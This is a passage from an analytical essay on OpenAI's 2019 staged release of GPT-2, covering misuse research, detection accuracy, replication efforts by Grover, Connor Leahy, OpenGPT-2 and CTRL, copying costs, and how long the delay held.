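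OpenAI also acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August. By the reasoning it gave in May, there was then little point in waiting. It said it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the community a test case of a complete staged release, although the February announcement contained no such plan. The last three months of waiting were therefore at least as much for the rehearsal that "Cameron" described to Shevlane as for preventing misuse.

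A gate can also only hold back the next model, because OpenAI could not recall the ones it had already published.

OpenAI consulted security experts, policymakers and other laboratories, but it made every decision itself. It also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, but that project was about AI research in general and had published nothing by November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose who gets early access. One reason was that auditors might otherwise fear losing their access if they shared unflattering results. OpenAI could end the GPT-2 contract with 30 days' notice, which gave some basis for that fear. A board would have made the testing more independent,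 but OpenAI would presumably still have decided whether to release the model after the tests.

Once a model was public, OpenAI could influence its use only through the licence. Its GitHub page first listed the ordinary MIT licence and later a "Modified MIT" one, which covered the weights as well as the code. The modified licence added only the requests about responsible use and labelling. To enforce even the labelling, OpenAI would have had to identify unlabelled GPT-2 text, and it judged its best detector, at about 95 per cent accuracy, not good enough to use alone. The same difficulty came up years later on a mailing list where open-source specialists review new licences. In the thread *Notice requirement for model output*, a reviewer of a different licence asked whether a blogger who wrote "some images created using AI" in the site's terms of use would be in breach, and was not sure how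 anyone could determine compliance.

In the summer of 2019, a partner university that wanted the full model had to accept unlimited liability, report every four weeks and avoid commercial use. But by the end of the year, anyone could download the same weights and build a product with them.

Few researchers got access through the earlier, stricter process. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that each agreement required detailed negotiation and that no standard approach would fit every case, though OpenAI published its contract as a template for others. They also pointed to a conflict between wider access and security, because each additional partner made a leak more likely. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models under the same terms, and compared this to how genomics researchers share data. They also worried that private sharing could disadvantage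 researchers with little computing power. Those researchers could not afford to train a copy of the full GPT-2, so until November they had only OpenAI's fixed samples to study.

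## What the research on misuse found, and what happened later

In February 2019, OpenAI had little evidence for most of the harms it listed. By November, it and its partners had studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, whether extremists could use the model, how well software could detect its text, and what biases the model had learned from the web. Solaiman and colleagues collected the results in the final report.

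### What readers made of GPT-2's news

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain ran the survey experiments on news writing. They published the results a year later in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), with Miles Brundage of OpenAI as third author. Kreps paid for the work out of her own research funds, and OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. The three disclosed all this, but one of the people behind the release had still helped write the main study of how convincing the model was.

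The first experiment used a May 2019 New York Times article about the North Korean UN ambassador's protest against the American seizure of a cargo ship. The team gave GPT-2 the opening sentence or two and had it write the rest. According to the study's methodological *Appendix* (2020), about 500 people took part for each of the three larger models. The team recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read either the original story or a GPT-2 version and rated it very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible. They also said whether they would share it, and gave their opinion of North Korea before and after reading.

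In August, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group had found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for a real New York Times article. Because about one in six readers doubted the real article, the 11-point gap seems smaller than it would if everyone had believed it.

The team hand-picked these stories to imitate a propagandist with decent English and time to spare, throwing out any with bad grammar, wrong facts or sudden changes of subject. One rejected story shifted from Kim Jong Un to a recipe-like passage about a green Easter cake. The team cited two other stories as examples of the mistakes it screened for. One put Congressman Ted Lieu in charge of a committee that doesn't exist, and the other explained "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. But both passages appear in the *Appendix* among the 355M model's stories that were shown to readers. Either the team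 described its screening loosely or these were the best stories that model could produce. Readers in the first round, which seems to have used these stories, still gave high credibility ratings.

Selecting stories this way makes the test realistic for a patient attacker. It doesn't test the danger Brundage had stressed in February, cheap text in enormous quantities, because the ratings don't include how many drafts somebody had to read and reject for each usable story. The respondents also differed from the general public. More than half had a college degree, compared with about a third of Americans, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by well over three to two. These figures don't show which way the skew moved the results.

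Kreps and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from a journalist's and that party loyalties affected which stories they believed, but that reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. In a later Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain argued that this last finding was less comforting than it sounds. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 election, had been trying to entrench existing divisions, so testing whether people change their minds doesn't show whether such a campaign worked. They also worried that sheer noise might make citizens stop listening to anything. The survey could not measure either effect, since each person read a single article once.

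### The gain from the largest model

The Cornell researchers also compared the models by giving each a credibility score out of ten, based on responses from about 200 people per model. The table shows these scores beside the accuracy of the simple detector that OpenAI had published in May. A detector that guessed at random would have been right half the time.

| Model | Credibility score out of 10 | Detector's accuracy on text drawn from the whole vocabulary | Detector's accuracy on text limited to the 40 likeliest choices |
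|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | not surveyed | 88% | 97% |
| 355M | 6.07 | 89% | 95% |
| 774M | 6.72 | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 74% | 93% |

Going from 355M to 774M parameters raised the credibility score by 0.65 points, but going from 774M to the full model raised it by only 0.19, although both steps roughly doubled the number of parameters. In November, OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model". If the 774M model was already public and its text was almost as believable, publishing the larger one gave propagandists little new.

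That argument is sound as far as the survey goes, but the survey had only 200 people per model. Solaiman and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference between the two largest models, but a sample that small could have missed a real one. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of two points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale but not a published figure, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 points either way. The full model could then have been anywhere from slightly less credible than the 774M model to nearly 0.6 points more credible, an increase almost as big as the previous one.

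Judging each model only against the last one released is also risky, because a developer could go from harmless to dangerous in ten steps, each too small to object to. By November, OpenAI had already taken the larger step and was deciding whether to add a little more risk. Readers' ratings had risen most between the 355M and 774M models, and the detector's accuracy on text drawn from the whole vocabulary had also fallen most there, by 12 percentage points. If any release deserved a longer wait, these figures suggest it was the 774M model in August.

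### Recognising the text automatically

The simple detector counted how often single words and pairs of words occurred in a document, and learned which frequencies were typical of GPT-2 and which of people. Text from larger models was harder to detect because its word use was closer to people's.

The sampling method mattered more than the model's size. When GPT-2 chose from its whole vocabulary, it sometimes picked a rare, unsuitable word, which put human readers off but kept the overall word frequencies natural. Limiting the choice to 40 candidates removed most of these mistakes but made common words too common, which the detector could pick up. Someone who wanted to fool both people and software therefore faced a trade-off, though a mild one, because fine-tuning made the text harder to detect again. On text from the model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, the detector's accuracy fell from 93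 to 70 per cent. About half of that fall came from the reviews being shorter than web pages.

In November, OpenAI published a stronger detector based on RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that analyses text rather than generating it. OpenAI fine-tuned it to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the human-written pages in GPT-2's training data, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time. Training it on text generated with a mixture of sampling methods made it more reliable, as did training it on the larger models' output.

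At that accuracy, most of the posts flagged on a large website could be written by people. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that was 95 per cent accurate on both kinds would catch 9,500 of them but also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written posts, so only about one flagged post in six would be machine-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would flag 9,990 posts correctly and 990 wrongly. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate, for much the same reason. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with metadata, such as when and from which account somebody posted.

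Detection was also the only subject on which the research gave a positive reason to publish. OpenAI said it was releasing the full weights partly to help others detect GPT-2's output, but admitted that publishing its detector would help people evade it. Critics had already argued that releasing the model would help detection. Vanya Cohen, who had built a copy of GPT-2, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's fixed samples were enough to train a basic detector, but without the weights nobody outside the partnerships could test it against fine-tuned versions or new ways of sampling. The delay therefore hindered some of the research it was supposed to make time for.

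### Extremist propaganda

The Middlebury centre found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Automated detectors did poorly on the resulting text, but the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was generating it.

This was the clearest demonstration of misuse in the whole programme, but it came from researchers and left open whether extremist groups wanted such a tool. They already had plenty of propaganda, and a movement that recruits through personal contact may gain little from more pamphlets. The finding also applied to every version that outsiders could fine-tune, which by November included the first three models. Withholding only the largest model would have reduced the quality of what an extremist could make, but the Middlebury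 result did not show by how much.

### Bias

OpenAI's work on bias was the least developed of the four lines of research. Its staff probed GPT-2 for prejudices about gender, race and religion by prompting it and examining what it wrote. OpenAI described this as a qualitative, in-house evaluation, said the probes weren't comprehensive, and called for common standards. It put a summary in a model card, a short document published with a model to explain its limits. In the card, OpenAI advised against using GPT-2 in systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the biases relevant to that use. It also reported no statistically significant difference on the probes between the 774M and full models.

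Staged release is poorly suited to harm from bias. A biased model can hurt people even when its operator means no harm, for example by sorting job applications unfairly, and monitoring extremist forums won't reveal this. The two largest models had similar bias scores, so the results gave no reason to treat the full model differently from the one already public. They were a reason for care with every size, including the small model OpenAI had published on the first day.

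### Whether any result moved a date

No published evidence suggests that research findings delayed or sped up any release. The persuasion findings made OpenAI more cautious in August but did not delay the 774M model, and the credibility scores supported a November release that OpenAI had already planned.

The *Appendix* gives conflicting dates for the Cornell team's surveys, which makes OpenAI's August decision to release the 774M model harder to follow. The text dates the survey on that model to 9 September 2019, after the release, but a table on the next page dates it to 10 August, shortly before. For the full model, the text gives 10 August and the table gives 24 July. If the dates in the text are right, OpenAI released the 774M model before the Cornell team had tested readers' reactions to it, and the partner research could have informed that decision only through results on other model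 sizes.

The studies may still have mattered. A much worse finding might have stopped the release, and MIT Technology Review thought the partners had quantified threats that were previously speculative. According to the record, though, OpenAI kept to its schedule after every result, good or bad.

### The search for misuse in the wild

By August, OpenAI's monitoring had found no attempts at malicious use, and in November it still reported no strong evidence of any. Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, where an attacker sends huge numbers of messages and needs only a few victims, but had found no code or documentation for such a scheme and no actual case. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

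A few months of monitoring was a weak test of harm. The full model was not public during that time, and the 774M model had been out for less than three months, so the result mostly concerned the smaller models, which wrote worse. Unless people seriously misusing the model boasted or made a mistake, OpenAI could have detected them only by recognising their text, and its own research had just shown that this was unreliable.

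If OpenAI had a one in ten chance of noticing any given operation, it would have missed all of ten separate operations about a third of the time. Its monitoring could rule out large amounts of crude, obvious abuse, but not misuse by a handful of careful people.

A longer wait might not have helped much either, because harm that depended on a convenient product could not appear until someone built one. Even with Talk to Transformer online, anyone who wanted thousands of tailored messages still had to run the software themselves.

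### Clark's verdict after five years

In his anniversary essay of June 2024, Clark wrote that every misuse on the February list had by then occurred, mostly with much better systems released far later. He said these misuses had so far mattered less than OpenAI's staff expected. "The internet still has integrity," he wrote. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had been filling the web with low-grade text to make money from page views, which the list omitted. Doing this requires no malice or political aim.

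Clark connected the timing to ease of use. Annoying and harmful uses grew once products such as ChatGPT gave the technology a simple interface, just as abuse of artificial images had grown with simple websites and then with Stable Diffusion. This is a problem for the theory behind the staged release, which treated the size of the model as the thing to control, because on Clark's account the interface mattered at least as much.

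He compared people who forecast such risks to traders who are right about a market but run out of money before their prediction comes true. He singled out one of the few experiments behind OpenAI's warnings, a comparison of synthetic and real news articles, as helpful because it gave the discussion some facts.

He also doubted that holding GPT-2 back could have worked for long. He cited an estimate that the full model cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculated that the same job cost roughly $250 in 2024. That is a 200-fold fall in five years, or an average halving about every eight months. At that rate, the cost would have fallen by only slightly more than half in the nine months between the announcement and the final release. Delay could still matter for a model that costs many millions to train, because most people couldn't afford it even after several halvings, but GPT-2 cost far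 less than that.

By 2024 these doubts had changed Clark's views on policy. He said he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make it harder to publish large models openly, or pause AI development worldwide. He argued that powers given to governments are hard to take back, and that the risk models used to justify them might be as wrong about timing as OpenAI's had been. He accepted that strong regulation might be needed if models kept improving as he expected. He had an interest in the outcome because he had co-founded a company that such rules would bind, and he supported his account of what had gone wrong since 2019 with impressions rather than counts of incidents. But he was also criticising a decision he had signed and publicly defended, so his admission about timing is more credible than the policy conclusions he drew from it.

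### Propaganda and fraud since then

Records from the companies that host the models support much of Clark's account. In May 2024, a few days before his essay, OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operators had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and fix software. OpenAI judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. However, OpenAI could report only the campaigns it caught, and it had some reason to describe them as failures.

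*Generative Propaganda* (2025), an independent study by Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, comes closer to testing the fears raised in 2019. It examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had begun using AI tools to produce its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is close to what OpenAI had warned of, cheaper production without a loss of quality, but the site's use of AI came four years after GPT-2 and involved stronger models. The study did not measure whether the extra articles changed public opinion.

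The evidence on fraud is stronger, because a click or a payment is easier to count than a shift in opinion. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12 per cent for generic emails. It was 54 per cent both for emails that an AI system had researched and written for each recipient and for emails by human experts. GPT-2 could not have done the research, so a criminal using it in 2019 would have had to supply the personal details by hand.

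Anthropic has found its own model used in similar schemes. Its August 2025 threat intelligence report described a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 users a month, that used Claude and other models to help romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages. Many of these users presumably wrote poor English, which had once warned victims, and the bot let them write fluently.

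## How other groups copied GPT-2, and who held back

A staged release works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model, so OpenAI's strategy depended on others holding back, though they had never agreed to the plan. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had copied GPT-2.

### One publisher is enough

The number of groups able to copy a model can matter more than how careful most of them are. If six groups each have a copy, and each independently has a one in ten chance of publishing it, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. With twenty groups, it is about 12 per cent. In 2016 Nick Bostrom and two co-authors named this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

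Shevlane argued that AI research was badly suited to this kind of restraint. In 2020 one of the field's main conferences accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Over half of the papers at such conferences normally come from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so most of the techniques needed to copy a new model are already published. Researchers also need papers for their careers, and when someone claims a model is dangerous, they can write papers on whether it is.

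Shevlane treated a trained model as the product of code, data and computing power. OpenAI had already given outsiders a good start on the first two. He estimated that the computing power would cost $25,000 to $50,000 from a cloud provider. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. Over the next seven months, other groups made all three ingredients easier to get, though some of them withheld their own weights.

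### Grover

The first serious copy came in late May, from a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The team had started in April. Their models, called Grover, were similar to GPT-2 but trained only on news articles and details such as the headline and web address. Someone who wanted a fake story could supply a headline and the web address of a real newspaper, and Grover would write an article to match.

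This made Grover easier to steer than GPT-2, and its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that it took fewer attempts to get a realistic article. In the team's tests, people rated Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. For fake news, at least, Grover was probably a better tool than a GPT-2 model of the same size, so OpenAI's practice of judging models by parameter count did not work well for other groups' models.

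The team's purpose was defensive, so alongside the models that wrote articles, they trained others to recognise machine-written ones. Zellers thought these detectors were a good enough answer for the time being. He believed the biggest danger was withholding models like Grover from researchers, because somebody hostile would eventually build a better one and nobody would have studied how to detect its writing. He seems to have been willing to publish the largest Grover at once, but he held it back because some colleagues thought such models were dangerous and publishing it might "rub people the wrong way".

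The compromise restricted access only loosely. The team published the smaller writing models, detectors of every size and, unlike OpenAI, its training code. Researchers who wanted the largest writing model had only to email Zellers, who looked up their names on Google. Giving a real name helped, and a university address may have helped too. Shevlane also raised the possibility that an attacker could recover the writing model from the published detector, which was adapted from it. The team had not contacted OpenAI before publishing. In September it released the largest model too, on the grounds that several other large models were already public.

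Solaiman and colleagues counted Grover as support for OpenAI's approach and compared Zellers's emails to OpenAI's partnerships. The comparison is generous, since OpenAI bound its partners by contract. The Grover team did delay publishing a model even though they thought OpenAI exaggerated its risks, and OpenAI could not have required them to. But their training code soon helped people copy GPT-2 more than the withheld weights would have helped a spammer, who could already request them by email.

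### An undergraduate in Munich

On 6 June, Connor Leahy, a computer science student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in a blog post that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 (Leahy, 2019). He said he would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

Leahy had admired OpenAI, but he took its withholding of the model for corporate greed by "a big entity that's hoarding information". He described himself to Shevlane as a curious hacker who distrusted authority and was drawn to whatever was off limits. OpenAI had made GPT-2 into something mysterious and frightening, which Leahy thought might put off established researchers but which made copying the model "much cooler" to him. OpenAI had hoped its February announcement would limit the number of groups publishing a copy, but it helped motivate Leahy, one of the first people to try.

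In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy described how he had copied GPT-2. He estimated that he had spent about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money on preparing the data and testing. He had never before used TPUs, the chips Google designs for neural networks, or the type of network behind GPT-2. The main training run took about a week on a large cluster of TPUs that Google lent him for free. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80 per cent of what he needed, and that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same.

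The result doesn't support that last claim. Leahy measured his model properly with OpenAI's help and published the scores in *Addendum* (2019). The scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Test | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (a standard collection of English text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

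Leahy used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, but he concluded that his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. His first measurements had misled him, partly because he had let training text into the test. He also had to guess at settings that OpenAI's paper left out. He used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, because the usual one needed more memory than he had. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right, and blamed too little data and some of the optimiser settings. He believed another month and more money would have fixed the problem, and Leahy also thought the faults were easy to fix.

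### How Leahy changed his mind

Leahy had emailed OpenAI when he published his post, and by the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark and about two of the GPT-2 researchers. Leahy remembered Clark as understanding, and as offering information that might help him understand the situation. Clark went into more detail about misuse than OpenAI had in public, including Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away with a higher estimate of the harm and a much better opinion of the people at OpenAI, whom he described as "just like me", but he still intended to publish.

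He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build very capable AI safely and which Leahy admired. Shlegeris conceded that releasing the model would probably not do much direct harm, since a machine that produced "babbling text" was a small matter beside the systems he expected later. He was concerned about the habit laboratories were forming. If researchers punished a laboratory for taking its time over a model it was unsure about, laboratories would learn to rush, and would still rush when a mistake could be catastrophic. In his view, OpenAI's delay was a step towards a better norm even if GPT-2 was harmless, and Leahy was about to become well known as the first person to break it.

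This persuaded Leahy at once. He told Shevlane that the existing rule was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem. On 13 June, a week after his announcement, he wrote that he would keep the model to himself.

Leahy may have given up little by withholding his model, since he now knew it was poor, but a harmless model is also easier to release with a clear conscience. His own reasons were that somebody might save computing power by starting from his weights, and that publishing would undermine what he was now arguing. He also resisted a strong temptation to repair the model. His reversal is decent evidence that the argument about norms could persuade someone who rejected OpenAI's assessment of the risk, but weaker evidence of what someone would do with a working copy.

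Clark had argued from the risk of misuse, with better evidence than the public had, but he did not convince Leahy. Leahy was persuaded instead by an outsider, whose argument was similar to the symbolic motive that some OpenAI staff had for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI had put more weight on misuse when it presented the decision, so anyone who thought the model was harmless could easily conclude that there was no reason to cooperate.

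After he came to favor caution, Leahy still co-founded EleutherAI, which the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes as a grassroots collective working to open-source AI research.

### OpenGPT-2

On 20 August, OpenAI reported that laboratories could coordinate, citing as evidence that nobody had yet published a model the size of the full GPT-2. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students in computer science at Brown University, published one.

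Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues copied GPT-2 to make a point about OpenAI's method. In *OpenGPT-2*, they observed that delaying release relies on the model being hard to copy, yet two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied it. If those students could, many others could too, including people with worse intentions, who would then have the largest model while most researchers did not. They also adopted Zellers's argument that defenders needed such models.

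Gokaslan and Cohen relied heavily on work others had already done. They took Grover's training code and changed the objective to match GPT-2's, keeping most of the settings because Grover had trained on a similar amount of text. They collected pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had, using web-scraping software adapted from someone else's open project. They then removed Wikipedia, because several tests use it, and discarded near-duplicates and very short documents. They published the resulting collection, so the next group would not have to repeat the work.

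The copy's perplexity was close to the original's on most tests, and Shevlane placed it slightly behind the full GPT-2 but ahead of the 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI had released two days earlier. Leahy had failed with a similar amount of hardware, which suggests that the difference lay in the settings, of which the Brown students had a tested set from Grover.

They had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and got no reply, but they did not contact the policy team about their plan to publish. OpenAI therefore missed a chance to talk with them as it had with Leahy, who announced his plan more than three weeks before he meant to act on it. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they had been "largely unable" to learn how other groups' replication efforts were going. OpenAI said this was partly because such talks involve candour about private systems,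 and because it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation.

### Salesforce's CTRL

In September, researchers at Salesforce, a business-software company, published CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than the full GPT-2. Users could ask CTRL for a particular kind of writing, such as a news story, a review or a post in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum, by using labels called control codes. After the February announcement, many AI researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be very useful for malicious purposes. CTRL partly removed that obstacle, and anyone could download it.

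The Salesforce team defended the release by arguing that other scientists needed the model to check the results and that researchers working against misuse needed it to prepare. The team also doubted that scientists could prevent misuse by agreeing among themselves to hold things back. Like OpenAI, they attached a request to a permissive licence. They asked that nobody use the software to promote violence, hate, environmental destruction or several other harms, and acknowledged in their paper that the request had no legal force.

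Salesforce's researchers had discussed the release of CTRL beforehand with the Partnership on AI, but not with OpenAI's policy team. Shevlane regarded this as defecting from the staged release while taking care to do so ethically. Solaiman and colleagues, by contrast, cited the decision to publish CTRL as an example of a company trying out processes based on the Partnership's work. If a laboratory can follow such a process and still publish a model larger than the one OpenAI is withholding, the process encourages reflection but does not delay release.

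### What a copy cost

The published figures for the cost of copying GPT-2 range from under $10,000 to $500,000, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $43,000 | Leahy's estimate of the computing power he used, which Google gave him |
| €600–800 | What Leahy spent himself, on data and testing |
| About $500,000 | All the computing power Google gave the Brown students, for ten models |
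| About $50,000 | One training run of OpenGPT-2, at cloud prices |
| Under $10,000 | Gokaslan's estimate for a single run on a tight budget, taking more than a month |

The $50,000 and $500,000 figures are consistent, because Gokaslan and Cohen trained ten versions at $50,000 each. They changed the data or some other part of the method each time, and the first version turned out to be the best. Their post, whose title said they had copied GPT-2 "because you can too", originally included the $500,000 figure. A reader asked whether that meant anyone with a spare $500,000. Gokaslan and Cohen removed the figure because they thought it was misleading, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the computing power had been wasted.

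The lower estimate assumes the builder is willing to wait. A fast run needs many chips at once and software that makes them easy to use, and the cloud provider charges for both. Slower, less convenient machines can do the same training for less money.

None of these sums includes the builder's labour, and the cost of a single run is enough only if that run succeeds. Leahy's $43,000 produced a model worse than one he could have downloaded for free. Someone starting in the spring of 2019, without Grover's settings, should have expected to pay for several attempts. By the autumn a newcomer could copy a method that worked, but could also download OpenGPT-2 at no cost.

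Costs kept falling after that. Five years later, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) described a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on one rented server. Gokaslan concluded that the barrier to entry was already too low in 2019 for a staged release to work well. GPT-3 cost far more to train, which put it out of reach of two students with a borrowed cluster.

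### Google's chips and Nvidia's code

Leahy and the builders of Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all trained their models on Google's cloud service. Google wanted people to write software for its chips, called TPUs, and wasn't trying to undermine OpenAI. Code for training a very large model has to suit the hardware and takes work to move to another kind of chip, so a researcher who builds on a model trained on TPUs will probably keep using TPUs. Gokaslan told Shevlane that for a while it was much easier to train something like GPT-2 on TPUs than on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Each new paper on such a model was therefore an advertisement for TPUs, and companies that wanted to follow it up would have to pay to use them.

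The TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends computing power to researchers and start-ups, could be casual about granting access. Leahy got access without explaining what he wanted it for. He found that the machines lacked the memory for a model of GPT-2's full size, and he had more or less given up when the staff asked him for feedback. He sent detailed comments. When they asked whether he was writing anything about his work, he said he had been trying to make GPT-2 but would have needed a full cluster. They offered him one in an email that arrived while he was in a lecture, and he was astonished.

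Gokaslan and Cohen applied unsuccessfully through the programme's website, then found someone at Brown who knew its head. The head was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention and he did not want stories about Google giving away dangerous computing power. The staff who gave out the chips evidently knew of OpenAI's warning and treated it as a publicity problem.

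Nvidia followed Google in August with Megatron, a language model of 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. It published the code, which splits training across many GPUs, but withheld the weights. "Cameron", the senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane interviewed, said that Nvidia withheld them to avoid bad publicity. "Robin", from the policy team, pointed out that the decision also suited Nvidia's business, because the company profits when other people train models on its machines, whether or not it releases its own models. Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with Megatron's code and enough money could train a GPT-2.

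Nvidia withheld its model's weights, which kept a powerful text generator from people who could only download one, but it published the code, which made such generators easier to build for anyone who could afford to train them. OpenAI's staged release dealt mainly with weights and gave a chip company no incentive to slow the spread of training code.

### The groups that followed OpenAI

Several companies with GPT-2-like models did wait. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI system and was publicly committed to open source, trained a copy soon after February and announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. Someone there told Shevlane that getting ahead of OpenAI would have been unfair after borrowing so much from GPT-2, and that the company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. Fairness to OpenAI is a different motive from fear of misuse, because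 a company concerned only with fairness would have felt free to publish a model it had designed itself.

The Israeli company AI21 Labs released a text generator in August 2019, but only in a version about the size of the model OpenAI had released in May. Its staff said they thought the danger of fake news was overemphasised and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but would follow their colleagues' lead for now out of respect. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters for a June paper on detecting machine-written text, and did not publish the model.

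Larger companies still withheld language models after OpenAI released all of GPT-2. In January 2020, Google researchers described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but did not release the weights, mentioning safety and bias. The following month, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, and did not share its weights either. Microsoft researchers had earlier published a chatbot model trained on Reddit conversations but left out the small piece of code needed to generate replies, although replacements were easy to find and one of the researchers linked to them.

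It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI caused. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision on Turing-NLG to worries about text generation, and said that OpenAI had made "a loud enough noise" about the dangers to change other companies' incentives. He was crediting his own side, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers who had made these decisions. A company might also keep a 17-billion-parameter model to itself because it was expensive and useful. Hugging Face and AI21 are the strongest evidence of OpenAI's influence, since both said at the time that they were following OpenAI. AI21's case is especially strong because its staff disagreed with OpenAI about the risk.

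Companies mostly waited and universities mostly published, though Salesforce published and the Grover team waited. Shevlane attributed the pattern to how companies work. They review their researchers' papers before publication and can refuse permission. They also employ lawyers, press officers and, in the larger laboratories, policy staff whose job includes worrying about the risks of publishing. Cameron was in touch with such people at Microsoft. A European doctoral student said that a company paying someone $200,000 a year can tell them to follow a norm. Companies can also misuse their control over publication. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked one of its researchers, Timnit Gebru, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models, and many outsiders suspected that Google wanted to suppress the criticism.

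### The dinner in March

OpenAI had tried to get the large laboratories talking. In early March 2019, about three weeks after the announcement, its staff and those of the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and corporate managers discussed whether companies should add a check for possible malicious uses to their existing reviews of papers before publication. The guests did not reach agreement. Someone at the Partnership told Shevlane that one guest, a senior figure at a major laboratory who had recently designed its review process, left keen to look into adding such a check.

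Shevlane cited the dinner as an example of coordination, but it was a modest one. The Partnership could bring members together but had no authority over them, and the published accounts of the evening mention no commitment to hold back particular models. The dinner was also aimed at corporate laboratories. Those who tested the staged release that summer included a student in Munich and two at Brown, whom the Partnership had no obvious way of reaching. From June, OpenAI worked more formally with the Partnership on publication norms.

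### Four to seven months

Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. He estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. That range seems to cover the releases of Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL. Grover's largest model was available by email from late May, about three and a half months after GPT-2's announcement. OpenGPT-2 came out after six months and a week, and CTRL in the seventh month.

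Six months is the best single estimate of the delay for someone who could only download a finished model, since a spammer would have had to deceive Zellers to get one sooner. The delay was shorter for anyone able to train a model. The Grover team needed less than two months, and an intelligence agency with good engineers and $50,000 could have started in the week of the announcement. Solaiman and colleagues accepted this when they wrote that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skills and resources.

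The estimate also measures the delay against full publication in February. But OpenAI could instead have said nothing, and then Leahy, who was drawn by the mystery, and the Brown students, who wanted to refute the strategy, would not have had those reasons to copy the model. Some other group would have trained a similar model before long, given that Google was already discussing the generation of long articles, though nobody can say whether that would have happened before August. Part of the delay OpenAI gained by withholding the weights may only have offset the interest its own announcement had created.

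Luck also helped. If Leahy's settings had been right and Shlegeris had not called, a working copy would have been online on 1 July, four and a half months after GPT-2 was announced. Other groups had copies by August and, to their credit, kept them private, but one pair of students ended the wait by releasing theirs.

OpenAI kept the full model back for another eleven weeks after OpenGPT-2 appeared, although anyone could by then download the weights of a nearly equal model. Cameron acknowledged that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release in November. The staged release could therefore have stopped people from finding a model of this quality for only about six of its nine months.

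## How researchers and the press received it

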